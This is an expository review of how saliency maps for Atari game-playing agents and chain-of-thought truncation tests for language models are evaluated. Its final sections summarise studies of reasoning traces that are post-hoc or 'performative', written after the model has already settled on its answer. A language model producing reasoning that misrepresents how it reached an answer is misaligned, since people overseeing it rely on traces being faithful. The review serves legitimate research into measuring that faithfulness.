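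In the numbers Atrey and colleagues report for the object maps, the correlations are significant for three of the four manipulations, all except the fixed score. Their text instead says that only one is significant. For the Jacobian maps, they report highly significant correlations of 0.26 to 0.29 for the random, fixed and falling scores.

This may be a writing error, and the correlations are still weak, as the paper describes them. Even with an r of 0.274, a linear relationship accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation (0.274² ≈ 0.075). The p-values are also too small to trust. They match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent observations, although consecutive moments in a game are closely alike.

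Another difficulty is that when an agent died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero. An early death therefore lowers both reward and saliency relative to a game that continues, which could produce some positive correlation between them even if the maps are unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

But it is not clear why the hypothesis should predict a correlation here. A driver who follows road signs will keep reading them after someone swaps them around, and will end up in the wrong place. Likewise, if the agent uses the score as a guide, scrambling the score should spoil its play but leave its output as sensitive to the score as before. Atrey and colleagues found this combination, but it may have another cause. A score that does not match the board is unfamiliar to the agent, and Witty and colleagues found that unfamiliar boards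 alone can ruin an agent's play. So the experiment neither refutes the hypothesis nor gives it much support.

A more discriminating test would pair the board from one moment of the game with the score from another. If the agent had linked its moves to the score, it should make the moves it normally makes at that score, even when they make no sense on the board.

The score stayed bright on the saliency map when it was fixed or falling, so the experiment rules out the idea that it is bright because it keeps rising. The experiment also shows that the saliency could not have been used to predict which manipulation would do the most harm. Still, the map works fairly well as a simple measure of sensitivity, since the score was bright and changing it affected how the agent played.

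### Enemies near and far

Enemies in Amidar are salient only some of the time. Atrey and colleagues watched the videos and thought that enemies became salient when they came close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid colliding with them.

They first recorded the saliency of each of the five enemies and its Manhattan distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical distance) over 1,000 frames, without changing the game. They then moved salient enemies nearer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again. If closeness makes an enemy salient, the correlations between saliency and distance should be negative.

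| Enemy | Object maps, observed | Object maps, enemy moved | Perturbation maps, observed | Perturbation maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

For the object maps, Atrey and colleagues say there is clearly no correlation in the observed games. That is roughly right for enemies 1 and 5, but enemy 3 has a correlation in the wrong direction and enemy 4 has a moderate one in the right direction. The r of −0.298 given for enemy 2 is probably a misprint, because the p-value beside it is 0.35, which with 1,000 frames fits an r of about −0.03.

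They also report no correlation for the perturbation maps, but their numbers show one. All five observed correlations are negative, as the hypothesis predicts, ranging from about −0.19 to −0.32 with p-values of one in a hundred million or smaller. The Jacobian maps show a weaker correlation in the same direction for all five enemies (−0.06 to −0.15). As with the score, neighbouring frames are not independent, so the p-values exaggerate the certainty. The relationship is also loose, since distance accounts for only 4% to 10% of the variation in the perturbation maps. Still, close enemies did tend to be brighter, at least in this kind of map.

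When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, most of the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency disappeared. Enemy 4 had the strongest observed correlation in the perturbation maps, −0.320, but almost none once they set its distance themselves. One would expect this drop if something else, such as the stage of the game or the part of the board, affected both distance and saliency. The drop makes a better case for intervening than the paper's own argument, which treats the observed correlation as absent from the start.

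Enemy 1 is an exception. Moving it gave a correlation of −0.126, in the predicted direction, with p = 0.01. Among five tests, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about 5% of the time, so it is suggestive at most. The null results for the others are not very secure either, because the others were salient less often and so supplied less data. For enemy 2, the published r and p imply only about 110 observations. With that few, a true correlation of −0.2 would reach significance only a little more than half the time.

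The results for the Jacobian maps after moving the enemies are unusable because every slope, correlation and p-value in the table is exactly 0. A correlation of 0 cannot have a p-value of 0, which would mean overwhelming evidence of an effect. Perhaps the saliency never varied, in which case the correlation is undefined. Atrey and colleagues interpret the zeros as a sign that distance has no effect on saliency.

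The distance analysis may also have missed a real effect. An enemy on a parallel track can be a few pixels from the player and still have a long way to travel to reach it. And if enemies matter to the agent only at very close range, a straight line fitted over all distances would show little of the effect.

As with the tunnel, the behaviour itself needed a separate test, and Tosch and colleagues had already run one on an A2C agent. In training, the enemies had followed a lookup table that fixed their positions at each moment. Tosch and colleagues replaced the table with other rules, such as turning at random at every junction or chasing the player on sight, and in some games they started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well, but the researchers noticed that it was using up its jumps, which let the character pass an enemy, at the beginning of the game. When they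 removed the jumps, the agent died quickly under every rule except the familiar lookup table. They concluded that agents had memorized the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

This is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the correlations are. It may also explain why saliency depends so little on distance, since an agent that has memorized where the enemies will be has less need to see how close they are. The agent would still need to tell how far the game has progressed, which it could do from the displayed score. If it uses the score this way, that would connect the two Amidar cases, but neither group tested this.

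### Missing pass marks

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about the inside of a network needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. The template helps with the predictions, but Atrey and colleagues set no criteria for success or failure. They expected saliency on the tunnel to stay nearly the same when the wall moved, without saying in advance how large a change would count against the hypothesis.

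Suppose the average saliency in the box around the tunnel falls from 0.40 to 0.30 after mirroring. That fall is large if the average normally stays between 0.38 and 0.42 while the tunnel is in place, but it means nothing if the average normally varies between 0.20 and 0.60. Atrey and colleagues could have measured this range during ordinary play and set a limit before moving any bricks.

The standard of evidence also changed between cases. The paper's method section treats similar saliency after an intervention as evidence for a claim. In Breakout, the saliency changed, and the researchers counted this against the claim about tunnels. In the score experiment, the saliency stayed similar, but they counted this against the claim about the score because the reward had changed. They seem to have required saliency and reward to change together in that experiment, but they had not derived this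 requirement from the hypothesis beforehand.

When a test has no set threshold for passing, a critic's expectations can shape the verdict just as an enthusiast's can. Atrey and colleagues had good reasons to doubt saliency-based explanations, and two of their written summaries, of the score correlations and of the perturbation maps of enemies, make the evidence sound more negative than it is. They published the full tables, so readers can check the summaries against the data.

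The experiments also didn't include an agent known to have a general concept of tunnels. An agent trained on mirrored and shifted walls might have filled this role. If its saliency maps had highlighted the tunnel wherever it was moved, the ordinary agent's failure would be more informative. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether any agent would have passed the test.

### Wrong maps and wrong claims

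A saliency map is wrong if it is bright where changes hardly affect the output, or dark where they affect it a lot. A claim about a map can be wrong even when the map is right, because the claim can add a concept, a purpose or a degree of generality that the map doesn't measure. The experiments on Breakout and Amidar are mostly evidence that claims about the maps were wrong. None of them showed that a map had highlighted a part of the screen that made no difference to the agent.

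The maps could still be wrong in ways that these experiments were not designed to detect. Even if they are accurate, they are little help in predicting how an agent will behave. In the original Breakout frame, "the agent aims at tunnels" and "the agent's output depends on that part of the wall" both predict a bright patch in the same place. The two explanations make different predictions about what will happen when the tunnel is elsewhere, and the original map can't show which is right.

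Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. They say people may use the maps to form hypotheses but should then test these by experiment or with other methods. Their evidence supports this advice well, mainly because of Breakout and the earlier behavioural tests in Toybox. They go further and write that saliency maps cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between human concepts and an agent's behaviour. This is a reasonable warning about relying on maps alone, but establishing it as a finding about saliency maps in general would take far more than two deterministic games, one training algorithm and three kinds of map. They did not test attention maps, the basis of 9 of the 46 claims in their survey. They describe their choice of agent as arbitrary and say they emphasise the method.

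Later accounts tend to leave out these limits. According to Maier and colleagues, the study showed that popular saliency-based explanations of Atari agents are often unfalsifiable and do not hold up. The survey supports the charge of unfalsifiability for some claims, but the experiments tested only three hypotheses, all in Atrey and colleagues' own wording. The one closest to a published claim concerned tunnels, but Greydanus and colleagues had described a "tunneling mode" in agents with a memory of earlier frames, and the agent that failed to follow the mirrored tunnel was a feed-forward network without that memory.

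## Later tests of Atari maps with random networks, restored pixels and a changed Pong opponent

The experiments on Breakout and Amidar did not establish whether the maps themselves were faulty. Researchers have checked this by randomizing the network's weights to see whether the map changes. They have also blanked out the screen and restored it a few pixels at a time, starting with the regions that are brightest on the map, to see how soon the agent returns to its original choice.

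### Scrambling the network

If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change when the network's weights, the numbers set by training, are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced this randomisation test for image classifiers in 2018. In one version, the researchers randomised the network's layers cumulatively, from the one nearest the output to the one nearest the image, and made a new map after each step. They compared each new map with the original using several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

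Plain gradient maps, such as the Jacobian maps of Atari agents, changed as they should when the researchers scrambled the network. Maps made by guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however much of the network was scrambled. Guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures by discarding negative values while working back through the network.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the brightness of the pixel, so their maps can look similar even when the gradients are random. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a white object on a black background. If the trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.6, the map is 0, 0, 0.8, −0.6. Random gradients of −0.4, 0.7, −0.9 and 0.5 give 0, 0, −0.9, 0.5. The signs have flipped, but a heatmap that ignores signs highlights the same two pixels. In the 2018 experiments, the rank correlation with signs included dropped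 to zero almost as soon as the researchers began scrambling the network. The shape of a bird was still visible in such maps after they had scrambled several blocks, so someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the damage.

If a method fails this test, its maps cannot reveal what the network has learned, at least on the images tested. Passing does not prove that the maps are informative. Even a method that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would pass, because new weights would produce a new pattern.

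Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing the tests may not show much about a method either. Some of the original tests used pictures of single handwritten digits. An untrained network can still respond to shapes, so its map may highlight the digit. The correct map for the trained network would also highlight the digit, since the picture contains nothing else. A sound method can therefore produce similar maps for both networks and fail the test.

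In causal terms, the task affects both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses, so it confounds the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose averaging over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The last factor is the probability that the image came from task t.

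They then built tasks in which a trained network should rely on only part of the picture. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. It and plain gradients both passed the test on these tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They judged the differences by looking at example pictures, which the 2018 paper had warned against, but they had designed the tasks so that the correct region was known.

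Atari screens often resemble the single digits more than the paired photographs. In Pong, a few bright objects move over a plain background, and even a random network might respond to them. A map that highlights the ball and paddles is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned anything about them in training.

### Five kinds of map on four games

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the randomisation test to agents that played Breakout, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained the agents with DQN, an algorithm that teaches a network to predict the future reward for each possible action. They compared five saliency methods on 1,000 screens from each game. Each method alters the screen and records how the network's output changes.

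| Method | Change to the screen | Measure of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Covers one square at a time | Fall in the predicted reward for the chosen action |
| Noise Sensitivity, from Greydanus and colleagues | Blurs one circle at a time | Squared change, summed over all actions |
| RISE | Hides many random areas at once | Average predicted reward when the pixel is visible |
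| LIME | Blacks out combinations of irregular segments | Weights of a simple model fitted to the results |
| SARFA | Blurs or covers one area at a time | Change specific to the chosen action |

Most of the maps changed a great deal when Huber and colleagues scrambled the network's weights. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed relatively little when they scrambled the output layer, although that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Replacing the method's blurred circles with black ones made almost no difference, but measuring only the chosen action made its maps far more sensitive to the weights.

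The reason may be that the original formula squares the changes and so ignores their direction. If blurring a patch changes three action scores by +1, −1 and 0 before scrambling and by −1, 0 and +1 afterwards, the patch is equally bright in both maps. Huber and colleagues suspect that the formula picks up a general disturbance in the output layer. This is a fault in the map itself, not only in how people interpret it. But Greydanus and colleagues trained their agents with a different algorithm, so the fault may not be equally serious in the maps they published.

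LIME also appeared to fail on one of three similarity measures, probably because that measure compares edges and LIME divides a given screen into the same segments whichever network it is explaining. The edges of the segments therefore matched even when their brightness did not.

### Restoring the screen pixel by pixel

Huber and colleagues used an insertion metric to test whether the brightest pixels in a saliency map have the most effect on the agent's output. They hid every pixel on the screen, then uncovered 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with the brightest on the map. After each step they ran the network and recorded its output for the action it had chosen on the complete screen. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, this output should rise early, giving a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered.

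Suppose a screen has four equal regions, and the output is 0 when all are hidden and 1 when all are visible. One map ranks the regions ball, paddle, score, background, and another reverses that order.

| Regions restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball first | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Background first | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

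The area is the average height of the curve when straight lines join the points. For the first map it is (0/2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0/2)/4 = 0.75.

The opposite procedure, a deletion metric, removes the brightest pixels first and gives a map a better score the faster the output falls. Huber and colleagues rejected it as too similar to the way such maps are made. An occlusion map is bright where covering a patch lowered the output, so covering the brightest patches again nearly repeats the original measurement, and a map could score well just because it recorded that measurement correctly.

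They ran the insertion metric in four versions. Hidden pixels were either black or random noise, and the output was either the predicted reward or the chosen action's advantage over the agent's general prospects. The choice of output matters because part of the screen can show that a game is going well without favouring any particular move. The displayed score is a likely example, which might also help explain why it was bright in Amidar. The score was bright in maps from most methods, but in none of the SARFA maps the researchers inspected.

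The table below shows the results for Ms. Pac-Man, excluding the three versions of LIME. The last column gives the results when the researchers restored pixels according to a random map.

| Output and hidden pixels | Occlusion | Noise Sensitivity | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Predicted reward, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
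| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

Occlusion and SARFA did very well when the hidden pixels were black, but worse than a random map when they were noise. Both methods had used black patches to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues made occlusion maps with grey patches instead, the score for predicted reward with noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but performance with black pixels fell to about the level of a random map. The insertion metric therefore had the same problem that led Huber and colleagues to reject deletion, because a map still did best when the test hid pixels in much the same way as the method that produced it.

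No method did well in all four versions, even though the researchers had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chosen among them by insertion score. In Frostbite and Space Invaders on advantage with noise, the random map beat every method in the main comparison. Including a random map improved the design, because without it readers could not tell that some of these scores were poor.

A higher score also may not always mean a better map. For predicted reward, the researchers divided each value by the value for the complete screen. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as the random map's scores suggest, an area of 3.08 means that the agent expected about three times as much reward from partly hidden screens as from the real one. Atrey and colleagues objected to blurred screens because the game could never produce them, and the same objection could be made to partly hidden screens.

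### The opponent in Pong

Even a map that ranked every pixel correctly would not show how the agent uses the pixels. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent could learn to return the ball by watching either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes Pong agents that had learned to follow the opponent's paddle. Saliency maps of these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as people would expect if the agents understood the game. The maps therefore gave no reason to suspect that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball.

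HackAtari is the collection of altered Atari games that Blüml and colleagues later enlarged and tested with human players. In Pong, memory cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. In a version called Lazy Enemy, the program works out the ball's direction by comparing its position with its position one step earlier. While the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program holds the opponent's paddle where it was when it hit the ball. The opponent moves normally again once the agent returns the ball.

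The ball remains visible, so an agent that tracked it should have no trouble. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents trained with the algorithm PPO. They scored each game as points won minus points lost, which can range from −21 to 21. The average fell from 16.0 in the original game to −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start averaged 18.1, so the altered game was no harder to learn. Human players were much worse at Pong, but their average barely changed, from −13.7 in the original to −12.2 in the new version. These averages may come from as few as three people.

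Blüml and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with agents from six algorithms.

| Algorithm | Original Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |

Performance collapsed in five of the six agents. IMPALA's small fall is within measurement uncertainty, so reliance on the opponent is common among Pong agents but not inevitable. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method, which collects experience from many copies of the game and corrects for differences between them, may explain its robustness, but they did not isolate the cause.

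These scores show that the other agents depended on the opponent's usual behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the agents used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, since unfamiliarity alone can ruin an agent's play, as it did in Amidar. In Breakout, colouring the player's paddle and the ball red cut the PPO agents' score from 391 to 4. A more direct test in Pong would keep the ball on the same path, vary the height of the opponent's paddle and record where the agent moves. If the agent is following the opponent, its own paddle should end up at a different height each time.

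### Easier games and lower scores

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents on 17 games with one to four variations each. Although people had mostly scored higher after such changes, every type of agent did significantly worse overall. IMPALA still scored above expert human level on average, but its scores fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games used in the human study.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road full of moving cars. In one variation, for example, all the cars stand still. DQN, C51 and i-DQN agents scored between 27 and 33 in the original game but 0 in this variation. PPO agents fell from 31 to about 8, while IMPALA rose slightly, from 33 to 35.

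Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. Some results have another possible explanation, because a change that removes danger can also remove a source of points. In Kangaroo, the player climbs towards a baby kangaroo and can earn points by punching monkeys on the way. Without the monkeys and their coconuts, the PPO agents' score fell from 13,525 to 0. Delfosse and colleagues had found that PPO agents trained only on the safe version also scored 0, while people averaged 12,200. The agents may never have learned to reach the baby, whether or not they had also learned a shortcut.

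Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still greatly reduced their performance. So a person could know exactly which objects an agent has identified without knowing how it will respond when one of them behaves differently.

### How researchers use saliency maps now

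Saliency maps remain popular for explaining agents. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers papers published up to 2024, counts 32 works that use them, more than for any other way of showing which features of a situation led to an action. Evaluation is less common. Of 238 papers on explaining agents by any method, 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, and 55 included a user study.

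Some recent work makes the evaluation part of how the map is produced. *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, by Zuo, Khan and colleagues, presents VisionMask, a second network trained to produce a map for each action the agent could take. The training rewards maps whose highlighted pixels are enough to make the agent choose the same action, while the remaining pixels leave it with no preference. It also favors maps with a small highlighted area.

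In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose its original action on 98.7% of screens filtered by VisionMask, compared with 46.1% for maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method. VisionMask also had the best insertion and deletion scores in five of six environments, and lost only on deletion in the sixth, Super Mario Bros. But its training optimises nearly the same thing as the first measure, which is how often the agent keeps its original action. Zuo and colleagues tested it on separate screens, which guards against memorising individual screens but not against this overlap. A network trained in this way might also find pixels that are enough to trigger an action, even if the agent normally relies on others.

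The insertion score again depended on how the researchers hid pixels. In Super Mario Bros., the score was 67.5% when VisionMask filled the hidden areas with the game's background and 51.7% when it filled them with black.

Zuo and colleagues also removed highlighted objects from a few screens. When they took out a shark in Seaquest, the agent stopped firing, which supports the claim that the shark mattered on that screen. In their user study, 63 people saw nine screens with the agent's action and a VisionMask map, and said whether the map helped them understand the decision. More than 89% found the maps helpful. This measures how plausible the maps are, since people can feel that they understand an agent without being able to predict what it will do.

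Beylier and colleagues use existing kinds of map to track how much saliency falls on each object throughout training. They measure it on the same 50 screens each time, so any change must come from the network's weights. This addresses much of the concern behind the randomisation test. They also repeat their main analyses with three other kinds of map.

In one experiment, the researchers made versions of Pong with two balls. For some agents only the first ball affected the reward, and for others both did. They trained 20 agents on each version, then gave each agent 100 trials in which it could reach either ball but not both. Agents more often went for the ball with the higher saliency, even when the balls' colours were swapped. Agents for which the second ball was worthless still sometimes went for it, and their maps still gave it some saliency. The maps therefore tended to match the agents'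 choices, but the result does not show what the network had learned about either ball.

Such findings may not carry over to other agents trained with the same algorithm. Recolouring the bricks in Breakout sometimes badly impaired the DQN agents of Beylier and colleagues, but when Blüml and colleagues coloured all the bricks red, their DQN agents scored 144, compared with 123 in the original game. The two studies' results might differ because of the new colour or the details of training.

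## Cutting a reasoning trace short

The standard intervention tests for reasoning traces come from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Their paper does not cite the Atari experiments of Atrey and colleagues, so similarities between the two studies are not evidence of influence.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (Lanham et al., 2023) examines how often a trace is post-hoc, meaning that the model writes it after its conclusion is already inevitable. In the truncation test, the model has to answer after only part of its trace. If the answer is the same as after the full trace, the missing sentences did not change it. Other tests in the paper add mistakes to the trace, paraphrase it, or replace it with filler.

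They tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, covering school science (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), algebra word problems (AQuA), logic (LogiQA), exams in 57 subjects (MMLU), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and choosing the most sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag). For each question they sampled 100 traces. After each trace they asked the model for the single most likely answer and read off the probability of each option letter.

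### From a cut trace to a score

A trace of n sentences gives n + 1 versions to test, from no sentences to the complete trace. Lanham and colleagues put each version into the prompt in place of the original, asked the model for an answer, and recorded whether it matched the model's answer after the complete trace, even if that answer was wrong.

Suppose a four-sentence trace for the television problem ends in (D), and the shortened versions give these invented results:

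| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | B | B | D | D | D |
| Match with final answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score is the area over the curve (AOC). *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a single trace as 1 minus the area under the curve of matches, with the length of the trace scaled to 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of (0/2 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 0.625, so the score is 0.375. A higher score means that more of the trace had to be in place before the model gave its final answer.

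If the answer never changes, the score is 0. If only the complete trace produces (D), the area under the curve is 0.5/4 and the score is 0.875, the highest possible for a four-sentence trace with this calculation. Lucky guesses make the practical maximum lower. A model that guessed at random among five options until it had the last sentence would match its final answer 20% of the time at each earlier cut, and would score 0.70 on average.

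The same average can also come from very different patterns. A score of 0.44 could mean that half the traces are needed in full and the other half not at all, or that the answer typically changes near the middle of every trace.

### Scores on eight sets of questions

Lanham and colleagues averaged the scores for each collection, weighting each length of trace by how common it was.

| Collection | Truncation score | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Gain in points |
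|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | 15.32 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | 1.02 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | 3.77 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | 4.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | 2.28 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | 0.77 |

On the bottom three collections, the trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA.

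Lanham and colleagues report little correlation between the score and the gain in accuracy. But the correlation in the table's figures is about 0.7. This depends entirely on AQuA, and among the other seven collections the correlation is about −0.1. LogiQA has the second-highest score, but the traces raise accuracy on it by only one point, so they must turn right answers into wrong ones almost as often as the reverse. The traces make the model less accurate on HellaSwag. Truncation therefore measures whether a trace changes the model's answer, and the change need not be an improvement.

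Accuracy without a trace is a much better guide to the score. Ranking the collections by that accuracy gives almost exactly the reverse of ranking them by score. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on its trace when it is less able to do the task without one. ARC Easy's score of 0.02 may then reflect the questions more than the traces, since the model already answers 96% of them correctly without a trace, which leaves little for a trace to change. Lanham and colleagues use the scores only for comparison and set no threshold above which a trace counts as faithful.

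### What a changed answer shows

Truncation resembles the blurring behind many saliency maps, since both remove part of a network's input and record how the output changes. Like the blurring formula, the truncation score ignores the direction of a change, so going from right to wrong counts the same as going from wrong to right. Both methods can also leave the network with another source of information, since an agent may remember where a blurred ball was, and a language model with a cut trace still has the question.

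Cutting a trace short removes everything after the cut, whereas blurring a patch of the screen leaves the rest alone. In the invented example, the answer stays at (D) from the second sentence onwards, but an experimenter can't tell from this whether the third sentence would have been enough to produce (D) without the second. Truncation is closer to the insertion metric that Huber and colleagues used on Atari maps, which restores a hidden screen piece by piece. The difference is that the order of the text fixes the order in which the pieces of a trace return.

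A changed answer shows that the output depends on the missing text but, as with the list of Catalan numbers, not that the text describes the computation. The trace for the television problem ends by stating that the answer is (D), so the model only has to repeat the letter. Lanham and colleagues note that their model almost always states its answer in the final steps. If the answer changes only when the sentence stating it is removed, the model is using its stated conclusion, but the test doesn't show how it reached that conclusion.

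*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) adds a useful control by checking whether the correct answer already appears in the truncated trace. On MGSM, a set of school math problems in several languages, the study attributes many of the accuracy gains at early and intermediate cuts to latent reasoning, meaning computation that the text does not spell out. Some of this computation could be small, since a model whose trace stops at "24% of 30%" has only one multiplication left.

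An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The question may have been easy, or the model may do internally the same calculation it writes down, in which case the trace could be accurate but unnecessary. Lanham and colleagues say that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning which is not post-hoc can be unfaithful. They also say it is unclear how much weight to give each of their tests, because they have no ground truth about whether any trace is faithful. They warn that their results may not apply to models trained without human feedback, which might follow their own text more closely.

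### Larger models

Lanham and colleagues compared models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To limit computation, they tested only the most drastic cut, which removes the whole trace. On seven of the eight collections, removing the trace changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, and on six it changed them more often than any other model's. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from writing a trace.

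They then tried addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, whose difficulty they could control. Larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without a trace, and models of a given size were more likely to do so on easier sums. They concluded that a model seems to produce faithful traces only when its ability at the task is neither too low nor too high.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models. Among the Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the larger ones again changed their answers less often. In the Pythia family, answers changed most often at about 1 billion parameters, instead of 13 billion as in the original comparison. But the smallest Pythia models did no better than guessing and tended to choose the same letter whatever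 the question. A model that always chooses (A) will give the same answer with and without a trace, so it will appear to ignore its reasoning.

To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model, without a trace, chose the same letter as before. They divided the original measure by this figure:

normalised score = P(same answer with and without trace) / P(same letter after shuffling)

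A model that always chooses (A) scores 1/1 = 1. A model that is always right, with or without a trace, still picks the correct option after the options are shuffled. With four options, that option has the same letter as before a quarter of the time, so the model scores 1/0.25 = 4. The correction separates the two models, and it removed most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the smallest Pythia models.

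Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalised score, compared with 2.5% for the original measure. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure captures faithfulness at all. However, the correction itself may have produced part of the relationship. As the example shows, the divisor tends to fall as a model becomes more accurate, which raises the score of accurate models whatever their traces are like. The doubt is still reasonable on simpler grounds, since an able model will often reach the same answer both times.

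Larger models do not rely less on their traces when the task requires one. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had open models of up to 14 billion parameters track four letters as they swapped places between boxes. On problems with four or more swaps, the capable models averaged 4.1% correct without written steps, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing. No model could solve these problems internally, so the trace was not redundant. Xin measured reliance by editing steps, not by truncation, and found that it rose with model size. With only two swaps, accuracy without steps rose from 9% for the smallest instruction-trained Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest, as one would expect from the 2023 result. Whether a larger model needs its trace less therefore depends on how much of the task it can do without one.

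### Truncation in models with long traces

Today's reasoning models write far longer traces than the assistant of 2023. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of Qwen3 models short after every sentence. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

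The 32% is an average over multiple-choice questions, mathematics, writing search queries and choosing software tools, so it depends on the mix of tasks. Answers hardly ever changed when the model was choosing a tool, while about half of the multiple-choice answers changed at least once.

Cutting a long trace at every sentence also reveals noise in the answers. In the multiple-choice and mathematics tasks, the answer switched briefly and then switched back about three times per trace. Datta and colleagues filtered out these switches by accepting a new answer only after it had lasted for several sentences. For example, if the answers are C, C, B, C, D, D, D and the filter requires two in a row, it removes the B and keeps the change from C to D. The original truncation score has no such filter, so each brief switch away from the final answer raises the score slightly.

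The title's claim that models "decide early" is stronger than the test supports. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026), an early correct answer means only that the answer can be recovered from that much of the trace, and a longer portion may still lead to a different one. A later check that confirms an answer leaves it unchanged, but the same check might have overturned a wrong answer. Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per question by stopping the model early but lost 2% in accuracy, so the later text was mostly but not entirely unnecessary.

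The difficulty of the questions also matters. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) forced early answers from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, both models could usually give their final answer from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, their early answers began near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning continued.

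Boppana and colleagues also asked a second language model to read each partial trace and judge whether it had settled on an answer. They call a trace performative when the model writing it can already give its final answer but the text continues as if the question were open. They measured this by comparing how fast the forced answers and the second model's judgements became accurate. A difference near 0 means that the two improved at about the same rate.

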